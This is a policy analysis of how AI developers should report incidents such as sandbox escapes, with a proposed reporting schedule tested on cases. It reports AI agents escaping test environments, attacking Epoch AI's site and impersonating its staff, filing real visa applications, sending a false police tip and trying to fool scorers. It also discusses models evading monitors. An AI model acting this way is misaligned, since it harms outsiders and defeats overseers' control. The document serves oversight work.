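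The benefit of a report depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it would be if nobody acted, and how much acting on the report would reduce that likelihood. Only the benefit that the report adds should count. If the developer would fix a flaw in its own sandbox anyway, the benefit comes from the fixes other developers make after hearing about the flaw. The downsides include the staff time spent by the sender and recipient, the risk of a leak, and the attention taken from other reports.

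More severe hazards should be reported at a lower probability, because severity raises the benefit of a report and leaves its cost about the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report costs $2,000, that a real hazard would lead to harm 10% of the time, and that a warning would halve that chance. Acting on a real hazard would then be worth 5% of the value of avoiding the harm.

| Harm at stake | Benefit of acting | Report if the probability exceeds |
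|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | 40% |
| $10 million | $500,000 | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |

A rule that covers only events more likely than not to matter is right only if acting on a real hazard is worth at most twice the cost of a report. For catastrophic harm, the formula justifies reports at very low odds, but nobody can tell a 1-in-25,000 event from a 1-in-2,500 event by reading a log, and AI developers lack the records that nuclear analysts use to calculate precursor probabilities. The formula is therefore more useful for drafting a rule than for applying one. The drafter can roughly estimate p for each kind of event and list the kinds that meet the threshold. Engineers then only have to check whether a listed event has occurred.

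### Ten thousand anomalies a year

Suppose AI developers' monitoring systems record 10,000 anomalies a year, of which 50 matter. A loose filter catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, so the regulator receives 40 useful reports and about 498 useless ones. A precise filter also catches 80% but wrongly flags only 1%, so the regulator receives the same 40 useful reports and about 100 useless ones. A strict filter also wrongly flags 1%, but catches only 25 of the 50 events that matter.

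| Filter | Useful reports | All reports | Share useful | Important events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (report everything) | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Loose | 40 | 538 | 7% | 10 |
| Precise | 40 | 140 | 29% | 10 |
| Strict | 25 | 125 | 20% | 25 |

The precise filter is better than the loose one, but it requires better information about each anomaly, such as whether the address an agent contacted belonged to the developer. A regulator that demands stronger evidence of danger without getting better information tends to end up with the strict filter instead.

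Replacing the loose filter with the strict one eliminates about 413 reports a year, of which 15, or about one in 28, are useful. The loose filter is therefore better whenever acting on a real hazard is worth more than about 28 times the cost of a report, or $55,000 if each report costs $2,000. An auditor who read only the submitted reports would still prefer the strict filter, because 20% of its reports are useful, compared with 7% of the loose filter's. The FDA's audit of cancer-trial reports, which found 14% informative, also examined only submitted reports, so it could not measure how many useful ones were missed.

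Reporting everything would catch the last ten important events but add about 946 extra reports for each. That would be worthwhile only if acting on one of those events was worth more than about $1.9 million.

These volumes are manageable for a regulator. At two hours a report, one person could read 538 reports in just over half a working year, and about ten people could read 10,000 in a year. Developers have to sort the anomalies first, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent alerts from automated monitors already create significant work for the people who check them.

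### Drug reactions that nobody reports

A real system can miss a far higher share of important events than the 20% in the loose filter. In many countries, health professionals report suspected reactions to drugs on the market voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive data collection with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

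Severity increased reporting less than one might expect. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two very different examples. Over six years, Canada's national system received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, however, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

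These figures mostly describe busy professionals using voluntary systems, so they don't predict how well an AI company would obey a legal duty. A system that misses 94% of cases may also miss a much smaller share of hazards, because one hazard can cause many cases. If each case independently has a 6% chance of being reported, the regulator has a 46% chance of hearing about at least one of ten cases, and a 95% chance with fifty. The regulator will therefore probably hear about a common drug reaction. But a flaw in an AI safeguard may appear only once or twice before it causes serious harm. If it appears twice, both events may be at the same company, which is likely to treat the second as it treated the first.

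A lower threshold would do little to address the reasons health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. In 86% of the studies, reasons for not reporting included not knowing how to recognise a reaction or what to report, or believing that only serious or unexpected reactions counted. In 85%, they included putting off the report, lacking time or wanting an easier method. Fear of a lawsuit appeared in 29%. These percentages count studies, not professionals, but they suggest that clear instructions and a short form matter at least as much as legal protection.

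### Banks that report too much

American banks have the opposite problem. They must file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a customer's transaction involves crime, even without proof. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

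*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how heavy penalties for silence can make such reports uninformative. In the model, a bank checks a transaction and gets an alarming or a reassuring result, which may be wrong. The bank can report the transaction or stay silent, but it cannot say how suspicious the transaction looks. The government fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that is later proved to be money laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

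As an invented example, suppose 1% of transactions are money laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. A transaction that the check flags then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that it clears has about a 0.11% chance. Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank $100 and that the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering.

| Fine for silence | Expected fine after an alarming result | Expected fine after a reassuring result | What the bank reports | Laundering among reported transactions |
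|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $417 | $6 | Alarming results only | 8.3% |
| $2 million | $8,333 | $112 | Everything | 1% |

At the higher fine, reporting every transaction costs the bank less than risking a fine for any it leaves out. The government then learns no more from the reports than if the bank had sent nothing. The same thing happens with a fine of only $200,000 if the government uncovers half of all unreported laundering, because the expected fine is the same. Takáts therefore concludes that fines should fall as a crime becomes more harmful, since the government will already be investigating it more intensively. A legislature that responded to an alarming AI incident by raising both fines and the number of investigations could make reports useless in the same way.

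Takáts's evidence fits the model but does not prove it. After the attacks of September 2001, the number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew more than twice as fast as before, while money-laundering prosecutions, which had peaked in 1999, did not recover. FinCEN warned in 2005 that institutions were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything, to avoid trouble. But prosecutions can fall for many other reasons, and the data cover only a few years.

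Italian evidence suggests the opposite. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspected banks later filed about 18% more reports than would otherwise have been expected. Reports that the authorities rated high-risk and low-risk increased by similar amounts, so the extra reports did not lower overall quality. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand.

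Bank of Italy staff wrote the study, which evaluated the Bank's own supervision. The authorities had not chosen banks at random, though the study adjusted for many differences between them. Even so, it is better evidence than the American trends. It is also compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it.

Italian banks also grade each report's risk from 1 to 5, which helps the recipient sort the reports. The banks in Takáts's model have no such scale. After inspections, the Italian banks rated a larger share of their reports as high-risk, although the authority's own ratings did not clearly change. A developer's grades could also help a regulator decide what to read first, but the regulator would have to check them.

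An AI developer has less reason than a bank to report too much, because a bank reports on its customers and a developer reports on itself. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, but this would be a bad idea for AI developers, who already have reasons to stay silent. Large fines are safest when they punish companies for concealing events on a clear list. If they also punish honest misjudgements about vague triggers, cautious lawyers will advise reporting everything.

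### A fixed number goes out of date

American financial institutions must also report any customer's cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. This rule requires almost no judgement, but the Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calculates that the equivalent threshold in 2023 was about $72,880, and that adjusting for inflation would have cut reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies using FinCEN's main portal opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

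Reports that go unused at first can still have value. In about two-thirds of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in a cash report, though only about 1% of its investigations began with one. Investigators apparently use these reports more to learn about people they already suspect than to find new suspects. A collection of short, searchable notices about AI safeguards could help investigators in the same way after a serious incident, even if nobody had read most of them before.

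A fixed count in an AI rule could go out of date quickly. If a developer had to file a report once its agents made 100 attempts in a month to use blocked connections, it could reach that threshold just by running ten times as many agents. A rate per 10,000 runs would stay useful for longer, but the regulator should still review it each year.

### When the count changes but the threshold does not

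The number of reports depends on much more than the wording of the rule:

reports received = events × share detected × share of detected events reported

Penalties for staying silent raise the last share, while penalties for the event itself lower it. Immunity can raise it too, but isn't always enough. Wei and Heim describe a confidential system for American railways, modelled on the aviation system and also run by NASA. Only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

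Publicity can raise or lower the number of reports. A company that expects to be named beside every report will probably send fewer. But once outsiders have exposed an event, the company loses little by reporting it, and may report similar events to show that it is being open. Ease of filing also affects the number. In about a third of the studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, professionals said they had no reporting form available. An AI developer whose monitoring software started filing notices automatically might suddenly send many more reports without having become less safe.

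*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an AI harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database's maintainers must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If 80% of harms passed each filter, only about 26% would reach the database. Dramatic failures of consumer chatbots pass more easily than most, so the database would also give a distorted picture of which failures are common.

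For these reasons, a falling count may mean fewer events or poorer detection. Reports linked to suspected human smuggling fell from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025, according to a FinCEN analysis summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). FinCEN noted that illegal crossings at the south-west border had also fallen significantly. That drop and the continued growth in suspicious activity reports overall both suggest that there was less smuggling, though some institutions may also have shifted their attention to other crimes. An AI regulator would need similar outside evidence, such as the number of intrusions that server owners trace to AI agents.

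### Checking what companies did not report

A regulator can look for missed events by sampling unreported logs, comparing developers' rates and planting known events.

Italian inspectors look for suspicious transactions that a bank failed to report, ask the bank to explain, and propose a penalty if the explanation is inadequate. An AI regulator could examine unreported anomalies in the same way, but a small random sample would find little. The loose filter leaves about 9,462 anomalies unreported, of which 10 matter, so a random sample of 500 has a 42% chance of including any of them. If the sample contained none, the regulator still could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 50 events had been missed. The regulator should therefore sample most heavily from events just below the threshold and from those in which a safeguard failed.

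Another approach is to search one part of the record thoroughly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the rate of spontaneous reports for two eye treatments with the rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. A regulator could similarly have outsiders examine every log from one month of a developer's tests and compare what they find with what the developer reported. The outsiders should also interview staff, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

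Sampling works only if the developer keeps records of the events it does not report. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that American banks have no explicit duty to document a decision not to file. That saves work for banks that review many alerts, but an AI developer with a few hundred serious anomalies a year could easily write the short signed notes suggested earlier.

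Comparing how much developers report takes less work than reading their logs. Italy's financial intelligence unit has calculated how many reports it would expect from each bank, given the bank's activity, its exposure to money laundering and the economy around it. A bank that files far fewer than expected may be missing suspicious transactions. The method suits a country with hundreds of banks better than an industry with a handful of frontier developers, whose tests also differ. If one developer reports 40 sandbox escapes per million test runs and another reports four, the second may have better sandboxes, easier tests or weaker monitoring. A regulator can use the comparison to decide which company to question, but not to determine which explanation is right.

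Planted events can help a regulator estimate how many real events go unreported. With the agreement of a few senior people, the regulator could stage harmless escapes in a developer's test environment without telling the staff who review the alerts. If the developer reported 16 out of 20, the regulator could estimate that it reports about 80% of such events. If the developer also reported 40 real events that mattered, the true number of those events was probably near 50. With only 20 planted events, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The estimated rate will also be too high if the planted events are easier to spot than real ones.

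Planted events test the whole process, including whether an engineer who notices something tells the people responsible for reporting it. That step appears to have failed at OpenAI in May 2026. The regulator could also use the results to decide how to treat honest mistakes. Takáts suggests exempting banks from fines for a period if they report well, and an AI regulator could do the same for developers that report most of the planted events.

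## A reporting schedule for AI developers, tested on cases

An engineer who learns from the logs that an AI agent has escaped needs a list of reportable events to check the incident against. Researchers, companies and government agencies have published parts of such a list since 2024, but they disagree, most of all about near misses.

### Who would report what to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of such a schedule before any American state had a frontier AI law. Developers would give details of current models and planned training runs only to government. They would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts. This information would include near misses and signs of dangerous capabilities, which developers would report even if no one had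 been injured.

Kolt and colleagues hoped to attract companies by sharing information only with developers that contributed some. They wanted any government body that received reports to have information security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to respond. Their list of what to report has no deadlines, so it suits an ongoing exchange of information better than an emergency.

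*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents, but only those that occur after a model's deployment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests in *All Governances Papers* that developers notify the relevant agency within 24 hours of discovering such an incident.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against waiting until deployment to require reports. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counted 22 documented incidents. Twelve happened during evaluations and six during internal tests. Another three began in training or evaluation environments and spread to public services. Only one happened in deployment, so a post-deployment rule would have missed the other 21. The true proportions may differ, because incidents at a developer's customers may never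 become known.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that reporting rules require developers to report near misses and cover training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also wants independent investigations of serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

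The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes a narrower view in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It would limit formal reports to precisely defined incidents and generally leave near misses and precursors to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad mandatory reporting requirements would make serious reports harder to spot and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

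Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. They handle technical standards, national security and civilian cybersecurity, respectively. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits set by its operator. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider, so the imaginary weekend escape would qualify. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

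| Proposal | What developers would report | Recipient | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Training plans, risk assessments, harms, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Government; other developers and experts for risks, harms and safeguards | The incentive is reciprocity |
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Incidents after deployment that threaten national security | The relevant government agency | Yes |
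| GovAI, 2026 | Incidents and near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use | The authorities that existing laws name, with lessons shared across the industry | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Precisely defined incidents; near misses and precursors through a separate channel | Government for incidents; mainly other developers for the rest | Only for defined incidents |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Affected parties, government and the public | No |

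The Forum's warning about the volume of reports fits the experience of drug regulators and banks. But the Forum's members would have to file those reports, and their voluntary agreement to share information gave no public authority a right to be told about the 2026 escapes. The Forum still describes sharing information with government as something to explore. A rule requiring near-miss reports can also be precise, so the Forum's case for clear definitions does not settle whether those definitions should include near misses.

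American policy is moving towards compulsory reporting, although its legal basis is weak. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Australia's government has proposed national rules that could require reports of "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in September, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

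### Three levels of report

The schedule below is illustrative, and no government has adopted it. It combines existing laws, published proposals and the methods of other industries described earlier. The elements marked "new" and the assignment of triggers to levels are this author's synthesis.

| | Immediate notice | Confidential report | Periodic figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triggers** | Imminent danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt yet; theft or escape of model weights; an agent in an outsider's system that the operator cannot confirm it has stopped (new) | An agent leaves its test environment with at most one tested safeguard remaining, or by an unlisted route (new); an agent acts on an outside person or system without authorisation; an agent deceives its operator or an evaluator outside a test for deception; somebody gains unauthorised access to weights without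 copying them; a model in internal use crosses a capability threshold; staff skip a planned safety test, or anyone switches off a safeguard outside an approved plan (new); a training error weakens monitoring (new) | Blocked escape attempts per 10,000 runs (new); escapes that left two or more safeguards (new); events assessed but not reported (new); share of runs monitored, and the usual delay before review (new); extent of internal use |
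| **Clock** | 24 hours from reasonable belief; affected outsiders at once | 72 hours from reasonable belief for the facts; 30 days for the analysis, with extensions (new combination) | Every three months |
| **Recipient** | An emergency office with staff on duty at all hours, and the affected outsider | A technical office that keeps reports confidential and cannot impose fines | The same technical office, which publishes combined totals each year |
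| **Evidence to attach** | What is happening, which systems are in danger, what the operator has shut down, and whom to call | Exact model and system version; instructions and settings; a timeline; which safeguards failed and which held; confirmation that the operator has preserved the logs | Number of runs, definitions, and any change in monitoring since the previous figures |

The immediate level follows the 24-hour duties in the state laws but does not require that an injury has already occurred. The recipient must be able to act on the notice. Without an emergency protocol, a notice sent overnight would only create a record. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for such protocols to cover AI systems that human oversight fails to constrain.

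Affected outsiders need to be notified separately because the emergency office may not know how to protect a particular server. The federal guidance includes coordination with affected parties only as a voluntary practice. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed.

The split deadline for confidential reports answers another of the Forum's objections, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must give a cause before they know it. The first notice would state only facts. Most of the kinds of evidence it would cover come from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), including settings such as the random seeds that investigators need to reconstruct a run. The developer would keep the bulky records and hand them over on request.

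Developers should report the periodic figures without waiting for a product launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favors putting such information in a separate regular report rather than in the document that accompanies a new model. Figures tied to a launch would never cover an unreleased prototype like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

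One report could satisfy several governments. California's emergency office can let developers comply with a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The state should use that power only if the federal standard covers at least as many events.

### A model leaves its test environment

The case for this trigger is that an escape proves a safeguard has failed, and an engineer can confirm the escape from network records. The main argument against it is that it could produce too many reports, since test environments are often imperfect and a developer running millions of agents may log many trivial escapes. Most of these would move into the periodic figures if developers counted the remaining safeguards, using the method adapted earlier from nuclear power.

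The boundary may also exist only in the model's instructions. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. A company could say no sandbox wall had failed. The schedule therefore has a separate trigger for unauthorised action on outsiders.

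### A model deceives its developer outside a test

Deception should be a reporting trigger because most of the other triggers depend on accurate records. If an agent falsifies its log, the developer may never learn that it left the sandbox. But models often make false statements by mistake, and if the rule required proof of intent, people would argue about what the model intended.

Under a narrower test based on the act, the operator would report when an agent altered, deleted or invented a record that a person or monitor relied on, and the run showed that the agent had the correct information. The test should drop California's further condition of a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the report's recipient can judge that risk later. The operator would include deception in tests designed to provoke it in the periodic figures.

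This wording would not settle every dispute. OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer, which counts only if the scorer is a monitor rather than part of the exercise. The rule should include scorers whose results the developer uses to decide whether a model is safe.

### Somebody reaches the weights and no harm follows

A developer cannot recall a copied model the way it can cancel a stolen password, which is a strong argument for reporting any model theft immediately.

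Access to model weights without copying is a harder case, because a report every time an engineer opened the wrong folder would be useless. A report might also describe a security hole before the company has closed it. The rule could exclude accidental access by staff if records show that nothing left the company. It should not exclude even brief access by an AI agent, because an agent that can read its own weights may be able to copy them. If the access records are missing, the developer should assume that a copy exists.

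### A model in internal use crosses a capability threshold

A report at this point would alert the government to a dangerous ability while the company can still add safeguards. Kolt and colleagues included evidence of such abilities in their 2024 list for the same reason.

The objection is that a hazardous capability has not yet caused any harm. Test results are also noisy, and the company that tests most thoroughly will have the most to report, so it could set vaguer or higher thresholds. These are good reasons to keep the reports confidential and attach no penalty to them, but they do not justify failing to report a model that hundreds of employees already use. The incentive to set high thresholds is harder to remove, and a regulator would eventually need to write a few minimum thresholds for every developer.

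### A developer skips a safety test or switches off a safeguard

A company can apply this trigger without interpreting a model's behaviour, because it knows whether it ran the test. The federal definition of a control incident would miss most such cases because it covers only what AI agents do. An engineer who disables a monitor, for example, has not caused a control incident, although the decision might create a near miss.

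Developers reasonably object that they remove safeguards on purpose to measure what a model can do, and that test plans change every week. The exemption for approved plans covers deliberate removals if the plan specifies a replacement safeguard. Developers would not have to report a rescheduled test if they completed it before the decision that depended on it, such as a release.

A company could still avoid reports by planning fewer tests, so the trigger works properly only if the law also sets a minimum for testing. The state laws largely leave testing requirements to each developer's own framework.

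### A training error weakens monitoring

Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting. If a fault in the training software penalises any reasoning that mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to break rules without mentioning it. Monitoring then produces fewer alerts, which the company could mistake for better behaviour.

Other developers use similar training methods and could make the same mistake, so a warning would help them. But training software always has faults, and measuring the effect of just one may take weeks. A full account could also reveal trade secrets.

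This is the weakest of the six candidates for a compulsory trigger, because it depends most on the developer's judgement. It belongs in the schedule only when the error affected a model that people or agents are using and the developer's safety framework relies on that monitor. The 72 hours should start when staff confirm that the error reached the training signal. The developer can leave measuring its effect to the later analysis.

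### Five events

**The Hugging Face breach.** OpenAI would have owed a confidential report on the escapes its staff noticed in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack. For the attack itself, a 24-hour deadline fits the wording better than a 72-hour one, because the operator has to confirm that the activity has stopped. When OpenAI's staff linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, OpenAI could not yet know whether the agents had left programs running or kept stolen passwords. A careful reader could still allow 72 hours, on the grounds that Hugging Face had already shut out the intruder and no agent was still active.

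**The false police tip.** In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay. The schedule would require a confidential report and a prompt warning to the police. A reader could argue that the warning should be immediate because a false tip can send officers to an innocent person's door, or that this was unnecessary because two months had passed without anyone being in danger. Either deadline would start when the company learned of the event, so neither would have shortened the longest delay, which came before Anthropic detected the tip. Only the schedule's periodic figure on review delays would have exposed that problem.

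**The attack on Epoch AI's website.** In October an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to attack the site and impersonated Epoch's staff (Neely 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). After Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they twice returned to the real site. Nobody was harmed, and no law required a report.

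Trajectory would owe a confidential report if the duty falls on whoever runs the agents. The agents had been instructed to persist, but that instruction did not authorise an attack on somebody else's website. It is less clear whether Trajectory owed immediate notice, because it thought it had stopped the activity when it redirected the agents, but they returned. The duty to report could also fall on the model's developer, and officials have yet to settle such questions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

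**The missing log (invented).** An agent repairing code at a frontier developer removes a logging function that keeps crashing. For 40 minutes, a monitor receives no logs from 300 other agents, until an engineer notices and restores the function. The agent had described its change accurately, so this is not deception. One reader would report the incident because an agent switched off a safeguard outside an approved plan. Another would call it an ordinary outage and count it in the periodic figures, since a backup later showed that the 300 agents had done nothing unusual.

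The backup shows what happened, but it could not have stopped an escape. Requiring reports only for outages above a minimum duration would make the rule clearer, but an agent may need only a few minutes to escape. A better amendment would exempt an accidental outage if another tested safeguard could have acted in time.

**The borderline score (invented).** A developer's framework sets a threshold at 60% on a 200-question test of how well a model can help with biological weapons. A model in internal use scores 58% with the standard tools and 63% with better search tools. The first score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. One reader would report nothing, because the framework specifies the standard tools. The other would report, because employees have the better tools and the second score describes what they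 can do with them. The rule should use the strongest set-up available to the model's users and require a report when a result first suggests that the model may have crossed the threshold. That would produce some false alarms, but each would do little harm.

### Will the list go out of date?

Some of the schedule will become outdated. NIST, NSA and CISA expect in their guidance that new technical solutions will keep changing how developers apply their practices, and they leave severity scoring to future work. Triggers that describe what a safeguard should prevent will last longer than triggers that name a technique. For example, "An agent reached a system its operator meant to deny it" covers escape methods that nobody has invented yet. The clause on unlisted routes covers some of the cases that the triggers miss.

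Each year, the regulator should also publish how many reports each trigger produced and how many of them led to a warning or repair. It could then drop any trigger whose reports are not worth the effort. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, assesses whether governments have published official records of receiving and handling specific incidents. Such records would let outsiders check the regulator's choices.

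The list of companies required to report may become outdated sooner than the list of events they must report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A duty confined to the largest developers would not cover whoever released such a worm. The government could not enforce a duty on every hobbyist, so for such systems it would have to rely mainly on reports from victims and independent researchers.

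### Would the reports help attackers?

A public list of triggers gives attackers little useful information. The federal guidance already warns developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. The reports are more sensitive because an office holding details of unrepaired flaws at every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

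The office should therefore collect less. In a first notice, a developer can report that an agent got through the sandbox but need not explain how, and it can keep the technical records until an investigator needs them. Other developers who use the same software need more detail, and should receive it as soon as they can act on it. Some risk would remain, but for a severe flaw that many companies share, it is usually smaller than the risk of leaving the others unaware.

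### Would the schedule teach developers or models to avoid detection?

The schedule requires figures on monitoring coverage to discourage developers from monitoring less, but those figures would need a legal minimum and the planted events described earlier. Fear of liability also gives developers a reason to monitor less. GovAI would test a safe harbour, and the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Protection should cover the use of the report itself, but not concealment or failure to fix a known fault.

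Models could learn about the schedule too, since it may end up in their training data once published. A capable model would probably infer even without it that developers object to escapes and falsified logs. But reports should stay out of training data if they reveal how each monitor works, what level of activity sets off an alert or which events are planted.

Fixing a reported problem may create a more dangerous one if the developer penalises the model in training for whatever its monitor catches, because the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. The 30-day analysis should therefore state whether the developer used the monitor's output in training, and how it checked afterwards that the monitor still worked.
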